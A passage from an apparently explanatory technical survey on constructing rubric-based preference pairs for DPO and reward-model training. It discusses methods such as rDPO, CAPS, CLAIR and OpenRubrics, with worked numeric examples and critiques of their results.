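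To qualify as chosen, a response needs full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. A rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. The totals must also differ by a minimum amount, which was 5 points in the reported tests. In this invented example, the rubric has three essential criteria worth 3 points each and two additional ones worth 2 points and 1 point:

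| Response | Essential criteria | Additional criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 11 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 | 7.5 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 5 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 9 |

Only A and C form a valid pair. B is flawed enough to be rejected but is within 5 points of both A and D. D can't be the rejected response because it has no essential flaw. From the valid pairs for a prompt, rDPO takes the four with the largest gaps and lets each response appear at most twice.

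One weakness of using raw point totals is that prompts with long rubrics pass the test more easily. A 5-point gap is 42% of the maximum on this 12-point rubric but only 17% on a 30-point one. Dividing each total by the rubric's maximum before applying the threshold would remove this difference.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three public benchmarks of questions about diagrams, charts and science. The starting policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 81.14. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.82, while training on rubric-selected pairs raised it to 82.69. Both datasets came from the policy's own responses, so the difference of nearly 7 points comes from how the pairs were selected. The gain over the starting policy was only 1.55 points.

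A broader in-house benchmark gave a similar result. The policy scored 59.48 initially, 52.36 when told to be concise, and 61.01 after training on concise responses. The paper emphasizes the gain of 8.65 points over the concise baseline, but most of that gain recovers what the policy lost when told to be concise.

The same benchmark shows which of the selection rules mattered:

| Version of rDPO | Average score |
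|---|---|
| Full method | 61.01 |
| Random gaps of at least 5 points | 60.76 |
| Smallest gaps of at least 5 points | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing a response | 59.34 |
| No essential-criteria rules | 58.36 |

Dropping the essential-criteria rules lowered the final score by 2.65 points, leaving the policy below its starting score. Choosing the largest gaps rather than random ones raised the score by only 0.25 points, which could easily be noise. Once a pair clears a minimum gap, a serious flaw in the rejected response seems to matter more than the widest possible gap. None of these versions removed the 5-point minimum, so the table doesn't show what effect it has.

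*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) builds a similar priority into the score itself. The score counts the mandatory rules that a response meets and adds a fraction below 1 for its average quality on principles graded from 0 to 100. A response that meets four rules with an average quality of 20 scores 4.20, and one that meets three rules with an average of 95 scores 3.94. This order is right if the rules are mandatory, but the size of the gap is misleading. The response that meets one fewer rule scores only 0.26 lower, while two responses that meet the same rules with average qualities of 95 and 20 differ by 0.74. A developer who uses this kind of score should set separate thresholds for rules and principles.

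### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

The two responses can also come from different models. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Omni-RRM* to train a reward model for images, video and audio. A stronger and a weaker model answered each question. Two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, then gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 10, picked the better one and explained the choice on five fixed criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety.

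The teachers preferred the weaker model's answer in 2% to 32% of pairs, depending on the two models and the teacher, so assuming that the stronger model always gives the better answer would have been easier but mislabelled many pairs. Kong and colleagues kept only pairs on which the teachers agreed and which passed further checks. This discarded 10% to 29% of the pairs and left about 41,000. In a sample of 300, the label matched the majority view of four human annotators 83% of the time.

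### Asking a teacher for chosen score levels

Sampling fails when the policy almost always meets a criterion or almost never does. If it meets a criterion with probability p, the chance that n responses include at least one success and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quality appears in 2% of responses, two samples have a 4% chance of including both a response with the quality and one without it, and 32 samples have a 48% chance. When sampling doesn't produce both, a teacher can write the missing kind of response.

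Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, used this approach to teach writing styles. He chose four rubrics, including one for absurd, unconventional prose and one for ornate prose, and three target levels: low, moderate and extremely high. The procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher receives a task, such as writing a film review, together with a rubric and a target level, and writes a response to match.
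2. It writes a second response to the same task at a different level.
3. For each level, it condenses the rubric into a system prompt (a standing instruction to the policy) of two or three sentences.
4. The two responses enter the dataset twice. Under the system prompt for absurd prose, the absurd review is the chosen one. Under the prompt for conventional prose, the label is reversed.

The reversal forces the policy to use the system prompt. DPO computes a reward for each review from the policy's probabilities. Let d be the absurd review's reward minus the conventional review's. If the policy ignores the system prompt, d is the same in both copies of the pair, and the combined loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d). This is lowest at d = 0, where the policy has learned no preference. The loss can fall further only if d differs between the two prompts, and training pushes d to be positive under one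 and negative under the other.

Gallego first checked that teachers could hit the targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their responses out of 100 against the rubric:

| Target level | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric or target | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| Low | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| Extremely high | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The full dataset had 900 samples. After training models on it with DPO, Gallego gave them system prompts for every combination of rubric and level, and measured accuracy as how often the judge's score fell in the intended band. Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.83, and four other models gained between 0.09 and 0.26. Some of them could already tell the levels apart before training. For Phi-4-14B, the rank correlation between target and score only rose from 0.92 to 0.93, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.77, so training mostly moved its scores into the right bands.

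The judge graded these responses with the same rubrics that had guided the teacher, so the test shows that the policy gained control over style but doesn't measure whether people like the results. Responses get top marks on one rubric for invented words, optional punctuation and fragments of code, and few readers would want an ordinary film review written that way. A teacher's deliberately poor response may also differ from the good one in ways that the rubric doesn't cover, and a developer has to test for those differences separately.

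Another drawback of teacher-written responses is that the policy might never have produced them. Yu and colleagues found that DPO converged slowly on pairs collected for a different family of models. Fine-tuning the policy on the chosen responses before running DPO lowered the final loss and made training more stable. Developers who use teacher-written pairs could try the same.

### Losing the margin and the deciding criterion

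Suppose one pair of responses has rubric scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and another has 0.90 and 0.20. Both pairs get the same label. If a multiplier of 5 fit people's choices, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the better response would win 56% of the time in the first pair and 97% of the time in the second. Training on ordinary labels treats both preferences as certain. A pair with scores of 0.25 and 0.20 also gets the same label, even though its chosen response is poor.

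The label also leaves out the criterion that decided the pair, which can do more damage. In the ibuprofen example, the chosen response stated the dose, but only the rejected one listed who should avoid the drug. DPO acts on whole responses, so it pushes the policy towards stating the dose but away from giving the warning, even though the rubric rewards both.

### Keeping some of the lost information

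The simplest precaution is to drop pairs whose scores are too close. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, describes a version that works with any judge's scores. The developers sampled four responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they required a gap of at least 2 and a top score above 6, so that a mediocre response could not be chosen merely for beating a worse one. They also excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

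The right threshold depends on the number of samples, because taking the best and worst of a group selects for the judge's errors as well as real differences. If the responses were equally good and the noise in their scores were normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.1 for four and 4.1 for 32. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the expected gap for 32 responses would be about 0.21. Averaging 25 independent scores for each response cuts the noise to a fifth, but doesn't remove a bias that the judge repeats every time.

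**Soft labels.** Instead of dropping close pairs, a developer can record a probability p that the higher-scoring response is better and train on

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

where d is again the reward gap that DPO computes, here between the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring response. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. For the close pair, with p = 0.56, that means a gap of 0.25, and for the clear pair, with p = 0.97, a gap of 3.5. At the start of training, the clear pair pushes the policy more than seven times as hard. With an ordinary label p is 1, and the loss keeps falling however far apart the two responses move. The probabilities depend on the multiplier, so this option again requires some human preference labels.

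A reward model can learn the scores directly. In Omni-RRM's reinforcement learning, 60% of the reward for a preference judgment depends on picking the right response and 40% on predicting the teachers' scores. If the teachers scored the two responses 9 and 2, a model that predicts 9 and 8 picks the right one but receives a reward of 0.76 instead of 1.

Kong and colleagues also kept the written explanations for each criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to write such explanations before giving its verdict. It averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for a model trained without them. Part of that gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the criteria.

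For a policy, a developer can put the criteria in the prompt, as in Gallego's system prompts. *RubricOpt* (2026) does this by adding rubric text to each pair in an existing dataset, without changing the responses or labels. It also measures how the chosen and rejected responses differ on each of eight qualities, and how often the difference agrees with the label. A developer could run the same check on each rubric criterion. If the rejected response gives the warning in 400 pairs and the chosen one in 300, the dataset as a whole discourages warnings.

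A stricter option is to keep only pairs in which the chosen response meets every criterion that the rejected one meets, and at least one more. No criterion then favors the rejected response, but only 130 of the 256 possible pairs in the earlier four-criterion count passed this test.

### When to use pairs instead of a direct reward

A developer who already has rubric scores could use them directly as rewards in GRPO instead of turning them into preference pairs. Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches, and both left direct rewards to future work, so the case for pairs is mostly practical.

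Pairs are the better choice when judging is slow or expensive, because all the judging happens before training. A judge that needs 25 scores per item would delay every step of GRPO. People can also inspect the finished pairs and remove bad labels. A policy training on a fixed dataset can't search for responses that exploit the judge, though it can still learn from mistakes already in the labels. Pairs also suit judges that can only compare responses. As Liu and Wang point out, such a judge can't score a single response, which makes it awkward to use as a direct reward, but its verdicts are already preference labels.

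Pairs also help when the rubric is reliable only for large differences. Chen and colleagues describe how rubrics separate poor responses from acceptable ones but are less able to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. GRPO can turn small score differences among strong responses into large advantages, whereas requiring a minimum score gap between paired responses excludes those prompts.

A direct reward uses more of the judge's scores than preference pairs do. rDPO scores 32 responses three times each, or 96 judgments per prompt, but its four pairs contain at most eight of those responses. GRPO would learn from all 32 and preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. It also scores new responses as the policy changes, while a fixed set of pairs goes out of date. Yu and colleagues reduced that problem by splitting their pairs into three stages and updating DPO's reference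 model between stages. This scored 61.01, compared with 59.27 for a single stage. If the judge takes little compute to run and the policy still has a lot to learn, the direct reward is usually worth trying first.

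## Checking what a synthetic pair teaches

Suppose a rubric rewards citing primary sources, and the higher-scoring response in a pair cites them. That response may also be longer and clearer. The label doesn't indicate which of these differences DPO should reinforce. If length separates chosen from rejected responses more reliably than citations do, the policy may learn to write longer responses. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, call this problem attribution ambiguity. Human choices have the same problem, because the options people choose between usually differ in many ways, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words*.

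### Accidental differences between chosen and rejected responses

Collecting more pairs doesn't help when the same accidental difference runs through all of them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one wrote every rejected response. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. A guesser who always picks the response with bullet points, and flips a coin when both or neither have them, finds the chosen response with

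accuracy = ½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so a dataset of any size contains the same shortcut.

Real datasets can be worse. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in a dataset where a judge had ranked responses from many models. Pairs from OLMo 2 models showed no such difference in length. But when Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, it ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time on math questions, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

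Training a small OLMo 2 model on the judge-ranked data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, since the judge compared the actual responses, whereas the two-model method assumed the larger model's response was always better. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved results for three of four policies, but they remained well below those from judge-ranked data.

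Existing preference data may also contain few examples of the quality a developer wants to teach. *RubricOpt* reports that in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the two responses differed in completeness in 47% of pairs but in the validity of their reasoning in only 15%. A developer who wants to teach sound reasoning may therefore do better to create pairs for that purpose.

### Building pairs around one criterion

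Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis, or CAPS, does this in six steps:

1. A model writes prompts, which Wang and colleagues call contexts, where the criterion should matter. It writes 10 per criterion for general and legal topics and two for medicine. The prompts should resemble real requests and not repeat the criterion.
2. Several models answer each prompt at different sampling temperatures, giving 20 responses.
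3. A criterion-aware judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on the criterion. Responses above 7 meet it, those below 7 fail it, and those at exactly 7 drop out.
4. A blind judge scores each response's overall quality from 1 to 10.
5. A context test keeps only the prompts where responses that meet the criterion also get better blind scores.
6. An attribution ratio filters and ranks the possible pairs, and up to five per prompt enter the dataset.

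Each judge scores a response three times, and the median counts. DPO then trains the policy on the pairs without showing it the criterion.

One of the legal pairs shows why the method needs two judges. A painter's unregistered studio can't repay a loan, and both responses correctly conclude that the lender can claim the money from the painter. The chosen response cites the rule that makes founders of unregistered organizations personally liable. The rejected one cites a company-law rule that doesn't apply, because the studio isn't a company. The blind judge gave the chosen response 9 and the rejected one 7, while the criterion-aware judge, which was given the correct rule, gave them 9 and 5.

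### The context test

A criterion about citing legal sources is useful for a question about a contract but irrelevant to a poem. To find the prompts where it matters, Wang and colleagues compare the blind scores of responses that meet the criterion with those of responses that fail it, using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (mean of those that meet it − mean of those that fail it) / s

s = √{[(n₁ − 1) · v₁ + (n₂ − 1) · v₂] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

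Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses in the two groups, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their blind scores, and s is the typical spread within a group. Each group needs at least two responses, and a prompt passes if d is between 0.5 and 2.0.

Suppose three responses that meet the criterion have blind scores of 8, 7 and 7, and three that fail it have 7, 6 and 5. The means are 7.33 and 6, and the variances are 0.33 and 1. The spread is √[(2 × 0.33 + 2 × 1) / 4] = 0.82, and d is 1.33 / 0.82 = 1.63, which passes.

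The upper limit removes prompts where the difference is too obvious to teach much, but it can also remove useful ones. If the scores were 8, 8, 7 and 6, 6, 5, the means would be 2 points apart and d would be 3.46. The limit would remove this prompt because the blind judge scored consistently, even though the criterion mattered more than in the first example.

Some criteria can pass the lower limit by chance. With ten responses in each group and normally distributed scores, a criterion with no effect would still produce a d of at least 0.5 about one time in seven.

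A larger problem is that the two groups may differ in other ways. If the strongest models cite sources and also write more clearly, citations will seem to improve quality even if the blind judge ignores them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with a reward model that scored movie reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, and comparing average rewards then made it seem that starting with a vowel lowered a review's score.

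Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the opening of each review, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, this raised the reward from −7.6 to −5.6. They therefore had GPT-4o revise its rewrite so that the review began with a vowel again. The reward stayed at −5.6, so the comparison between the two rewrites correctly showed that the opening vowel had no effect.

A developer could check a CAPS criterion in the same way. A model would remove the citations from some responses, then restore them in a second rewrite, and the developer would compare the two versions' blind scores. The comparison cancels side effects that occur in both rewrites, such as typo corrections, but not those that differ between removing and restoring citations, such as the change in length.

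### The attribution ratio

Even when a criterion matters for a prompt, two particular responses may differ mainly in something else. Wang and colleagues therefore compute, for each possible pair, the gap between the two criterion scores and the gap between the two blind scores:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / larger of the two gaps

If the chosen response leads by 5 points on the criterion and 2 points overall, the ratio is 5 / 5 = 1.0. If it leads by 2 points on the criterion and 4 overall, the ratio is 2 / 4 = 0.5, which is below the 0.6 threshold, so the pair is excluded. The chosen response must also have a blind score of at least 6 and lead by 1 to 5 points overall, and no response can appear in more than two pairs.

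The ratio can be used to find pairs whose overall gap is too large for the criterion to explain. But it is 1.0 whenever the criterion gap is larger than the overall gap, regardless of how else the responses differ. In the pair with a criterion gap of 5 and an overall gap of 2, the chosen response's length could account for the entire overall gap. The two gaps also measure different things, and nothing establishes that a point on one scale is equivalent to a point on the other.

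All three example pairs in the paper have a ratio of 1.0. In one of them, the user wants different ways of saying "thank you for your help", and the criterion calls for varied alternatives. The chosen response is more varied, but it is also longer, with about ten alternatives to the rejected response's five. The ratio can't show which of these differences the policy will learn.

The test also rejects very few kinds of pairs. The judges give whole-number scores, so a chosen response scores at least 8 on the criterion and a rejected one at most 6, a gap of at least 2. Since the overall gap can't exceed 5, the ratio falls below 0.6 only when the criterion gap is 2 and the overall gap is 4 or 5. A pair with a criterion gap of 3 and an overall gap of 5 is exactly at the threshold.

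Wang and colleagues rank the remaining pairs by the ratio times the overall gap, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. A pair with gaps of 4 on the criterion and 5 overall scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, while a pair with gaps of 8 and 2 scores 1.0 × 2 = 2. The ranking favors pairs with large gaps from both judges. This is a sensible way to choose reliable labels, but it can rank a pair above one with a higher attribution ratio, as it does here.

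### Results with general, medical and legal criteria

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three CAPS datasets and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs. IFBench tests whether responses follow precise instructions, and PLawBench and MSLR test legal work in Chinese.

| Benchmark | CAPS pairs | Before training | Human pairs | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
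| IFEval (strict) | 20,000 general | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 |
| IFBench (strict) | 20,000 general | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 20,000 general | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 20,000 general | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |
| HealthBench | 2,000 medical | 41.53 | 45.19 | 45.30 |
| PLawBench | 6,000 legal | 41.29 | 44.94 | 47.89 |
| MSLR | 6,000 legal | 55.58 | 45.03 | 61.62 |

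CAPS also came first on all seven benchmarks with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The legal results are the most useful to a developer without preference data, because the criteria came directly from about 2,000 provisions in six Chinese statutes. The human pairs lowered the MSLR score by more than 10 points, so general preference data was a poor substitute there.

The general results don't show that synthetic pairs can replace human labels, because the criteria used to create the synthetic pairs came from HelpSteer3's labelled pairs. The responses also came from different models, including some much larger than the policy. A more controlled test limited CAPS to 5,000 of these criteria. With 6,500 pairs, CAPS scored 32.33 on IFBench, compared with 31.33 for 10,000 human pairs. Doubling the CAPS pairs to 13,000 brought no further gain.

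Copying answers from stronger models doesn't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-235B's responses lowered its IFBench score from 25.67 to 24.33, and fine-tuning it on Gemma-4-31B's responses lowered the score to 23.33. But this control used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from contrasting strong and weak models' responses in DPO.

### Which parts of the method matter

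Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on pairs they selected in simpler ways. For the last three rows of the table, they removed one more part of CAPS each time, so the bottom row lacks all three.

| Pairs | IFBench (strict) | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Blind judge only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Criterion-aware judge only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
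| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| No ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| Also no attribution ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| Also no context test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Using both judges worked better than using either alone. Removing the checks lowered the score by 6.33 points on IFBench but by only 1.68 on PLawBench. Most of the gain on legal tasks must therefore come from earlier steps, such as writing prompts for a specific law and sorting responses by whether they apply it correctly.

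The rows don't show how much the context test contributes by itself, because Wang and colleagues removed it only after removing the other parts. On medical data they removed one check at a time, and the HealthBench score fell from 45.30 to 44.81 without the context test and to 44.62 without the attribution ratio. With the ratio in place, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 all gave scores between 45.30 and 45.50. At 0.4 the filter rejects almost nothing, so the ratio's benefit probably comes from ranking the pairs, or from chance.

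The effect of the random pairs is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that random labels do more harm in law, where a fluent response can rely on the wrong statute. But a random label is right as often as it is wrong, so on average it should teach the policy nothing, and yet the IFBench score rose by 4 points. All the results come from single runs, so part of that rise may be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, differences of about 2 points in the ablation are weak evidence. The IFBench scores match whole numbers of prompts out of 300, and if that is the size of the test, CAPS leads the human pairs by only eight prompts.

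Both judges are also the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. If it scores long responses higher, length can raise both scores and make the criterion seem to explain the pair. Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three other models on 50 pairs. The new attribution ratios had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 with the original ones, but different models can share a length bias. The blind judge also isn't always blind to the criterion. In the "thank you" example, the prompt includes an instruction to offer several choices, which reveals most of the criterion.

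The checks require many judge calls for each pair they produce. The medical pipeline started with 22,408 criteria and wrote two prompts for each. It sampled twenty responses per prompt, for a total of 896,320, and two judges scored each response three times, which took about 5.38 million calls. Only about 2,000 pairs remained, or one for every 2,700 calls. At the estimated total of $1,600 to $1,900, each pair cost less than a dollar. That is manageable with a cheap judge, but the cost could rise steeply with a better one.

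### Minimal edits

Another way to limit accidental differences is to create one response by editing the other. In CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes a response and a stronger model improves it while copying everything that doesn't need correcting. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but keeps the original outline.

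The table compares CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Overlap is the share of all distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. The last two columns show the best change in score among 18 saved versions of the policy on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Pairs | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
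| CLAIR revisions | 43.1% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two responses from the policy, ranked by a judge | 39.1% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two responses from other models, ranked by a judge | 18.1% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger model's own response against the policy's | 24.4% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

For the bottom row, GPT-4 Turbo, the same stronger model used in CLAIR, wrote a new response instead of revising the old one. The difference between the top and bottom rows suggests that similar responses make better pairs. It also provides the contrast missing from the CAPS distillation control and shows that a stronger model's responses can make poor training pairs even under DPO.

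But CLAIR's large gain depended on the training objective. DPO trains the model only to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen even if both become less likely. APO-zero separately raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, which suits CLAIR because the revision is usually better than what the policy would write. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than judge-ranked pairs on this version of the benchmark and about the same on a later one, so developers who plan to use DPO can't assume that minimal edits will help.

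The edits aren't very minimal either. Token overlap within a pair is only slightly higher than between two independent responses from the same policy. (Wang and colleagues describe the 43% figure as similarity between intended and actual attributions, but it measures shared tokens.) The reviser also had to make each response clearer, more correct and more engaging, so the label still doesn't identify a single cause. DPO on these pairs made the policy's responses 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for judge-ranked pairs.

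Edits can be stricter when they target a small part of the response. *EAVer* (2026) describes pairs for training a model to check facts. The chosen version copies the full record of searches and reasoning and corrects only the wrong verdicts, so the two versions can't differ in the evidence or how the model searched for it. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the opposite, so the policy can't succeed by always giving the same verdict. The method can't correct a bad search or a poorly organized explanation, because it leaves those parts unchanged.

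The two sides of a pair can also be too similar for the policy to detect the difference. In tests on questions about charts, *Learning More from Less* (2026) found that changing irrelevant details, such as colors or unrelated data points, made preference training less effective. But when only the details that affected the answer changed, training on the more similar half of the pairs gave worse results than training on the less similar half.

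### Teaching a model to ignore other differences

A developer can leave some accidental differences in place and add pairs that teach a reward model to ignore them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model rewrite responses to improve or worsen one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy. They then took pairs of responses, attached each pair to an unrelated question and labelled the pair a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the longer or better-formatted one should not score higher.

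The loss for a tie is the soft-label loss from the previous section with a probability of 0.5, so training pushes the two rewards together. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on edited pairs worked better when they added ties, whichever kind of tie they tried. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and pairwise judging, accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training.

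These results concern reward models, so they don't show whether ties would help a policy that trains directly with DPO. A developer can still check DPO pairs for shortcuts before training by fitting a classifier, like the one Curci and colleagues used, to predict the chosen response from features such as length, headings, lists and bold text. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the developer can remove some of the pairs in which those features predict the chosen response and test again. The test should cover each type of task separately, because chosen responses might have more headings in math and fewer in programming, which would cancel out in the full dataset. A criterion that asks for a list will produce a legitimate formatting difference, so the developer also has to read some of the pairs before removing them.

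## Extracting rubrics from labelled pairs

A developer who has preference labels but no rubric can ask a language model to infer the reasons behind them. The model receives a prompt, two responses and the label, and lists criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one doesn't. In the ibuprofen example, where the labeler chose response A, the model might write "states the dose in milligrams". If the labeler had chosen B, the model could just as easily have written "names who should avoid the drug". Both criteria describe real differences, and a single label can't show which the labeler cared about. Extraction methods therefore differ mainly in how they test a proposed criterion and in what information the rubric writer receives.

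### Principles for a whole dataset

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an early approach, reverses Constitutional AI, which used written principles to produce labels. It starts with the labels for an entire dataset and looks for a short list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices, and a second model groups those with similar meanings. One principle from each group is then tested, and the best performers form the constitution.

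Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a flat list of principles doesn't specify how to make a decision. If one principle favors brevity and another favors completeness, the judge still has to choose between them. A single explanation of each choice also misses much of the reasoning behind it, so *Democratic ICAI* has several simulated personas debate each comparison and collects their competing reasons. This produces more candidate principles, but they still need testing.

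### OpenRubrics and Rubric-RM

General principles also can't cover everything that matters for a particular prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, therefore extract a separate rubric for each prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini does this in three steps:

1. It turns each explicit requirement in the prompt, such as a word limit, into a hard rule.
2. It lists the specific ways in which the chosen response is better than the rejected one.
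3. It rewrites those differences as general principles, leaving out names, numbers and facts from the responses.

The third step stops the rubric from just describing the chosen response, but it also removes details an expert would check. For example, the sodium bicarbonate rubric of Gunjal and colleagues rewarded recommending the smaller dose. Under these instructions, that criterion would become something like "gives safe and accurate advice", and the judge would have to determine the right dose without the rubric's help.

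The next step is a consistency filter. A judge reads the rubric and the two responses without the label, and the rubric stays in the dataset only if the judge picks the chosen response. When a prompt has a ranking of more than two responses, the rubric has to reproduce the order of at least half of the pairs. This threshold is low, because four responses form six pairs, and a judge that guessed at random on each pair would get at least three right 66% of the time. The filter also drops the pairs that the judge got wrong, which makes the data more consistent without improving the rubric.

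Liu, Xu and colleagues then fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B, which together form Rubric-RM-8B. One copy, the rubric generator, learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone. The other, the judge, learns to compare two responses using the rubric, starting with the most important rule that it can check objectively. One test prompt required a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose a longer response that broke the limit, while Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose the shorter response.

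The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of labelled pairs. RM-R1 is a family of reward models that reason before choosing a response.

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B, writing rubrics and judging | 57.7 |
| RM-R1-7B, the best baseline of similar size | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without a rubric | 64.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1 Mini's rubrics | 71.3 |
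| Rubric-RM-8B, majority of five verdicts | 73.0 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues credit contrastive extraction and the filter for the gain of 12.4 points over the untuned model. But fine-tuning changed the judge as well as the rubrics, and Rubric-RM ended up close to the commercial models whose outputs it learned from. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying stronger models.

The gain also varies by benchmark. On FollowBench pairs, where one response breaks a stated constraint, Rubric-RM was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for RM-R1-7B. On HelpSteer3's human preferences, the scores were much closer, at 67.0% and 65.2%. The method helps most when the prompt already states what a good response needs, and a rubric writer can find those requirements without preference labels.

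Rubric-RM's labels also worked for training a policy with DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on them scored 73.9 on strict IFEval and 47.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.6 and 36.2 when trained on the checklist labels of Viswanathan and colleagues. The checklist labels led to higher scores on InFoBench (84.1 to 83.0) and Arena-Hard (54.6 to 52.9). Rubric-RM's lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 10.8 points to 4.2 after correcting for length, so part of it probably comes from longer responses. On HealthBench, labels from a version of Rubric-RM for science and medicine raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8, while RM-R1-7B's labels raised it to 22.7.

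Many of the preferences behind these rubrics came from AI models or programs rather than people. In the UltraFeedback data, the chosen response is the one an AI model scored highest. For one set of instruction-following pairs, programs checked which responses met every constraint. For medicine and science, two reward models ranked responses from several language models. A rubric extracted from a medical pair therefore explains the reward models' choice, although it may read like a doctor's reasoning.

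### Showing the responses to the rubric writer

Because Rubric-RM's generator sees only the prompt, a developer can generate one rubric per prompt, store it and apply it to every response. A generator that also reads the responses can focus on how they differ, but it has to produce a new rubric for each pair. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, and scores from 120 different rubrics aren't comparable. This makes such a generator a poor fit for GRPO, which needs rewards on a common scale.

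*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts this limitation and shows the generator both responses, but not the label. To create the generator's training data, Qwen3-235B first profiles each response separately. The profile records whether the response passes or fails on relevant dimensions, such as accuracy or completeness, quotes evidence from the response, and cites the part of the prompt that makes each point relevant.

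The model then compares the two profiles and writes as few rules as it needs to tell the responses apart. Its instructions forbid it to assume a winner from any label, which should make it harder for the model to invent reasons for a known result. However, the output template names response A as the expected winner, which may reveal the label. Qwen3-8B then learns to write rubrics from 3,000 examples that passed a consistency filter.

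An untuned Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks with these rubrics, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the profiles, and 76.4% without a rubric. The generator needed little data, since training it on 1,000 examples gave 85.6% and training it on 12,000 gave 86.0%.

Some of this accuracy reflects the generator's own judgment of the responses. In one geometry problem, its rubric requires the final answer to be 1 + √2, so the generator had to work out the answer or recognize it in the better response. In another case, one response breaks off mid-sentence, and the first rule forbids that. A generator that has identified the better response can write rules that select it, leaving the judge little to decide. CDRRM's results therefore don't show how well its generator would do if it saw only the prompt.

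### Merging criteria from many pairs

A difference that recurs across many pairs is less likely to be a coincidence. *SibylSense* (2026) includes a simple baseline that shows a model several labelled pairs at once. The model is prompted for criteria that separate most of the chosen responses from most of the rejected ones and contain no facts specific to one question.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extracts criteria from each pair separately and merges them afterwards. It applies this to AI-generated images, with the following steps:

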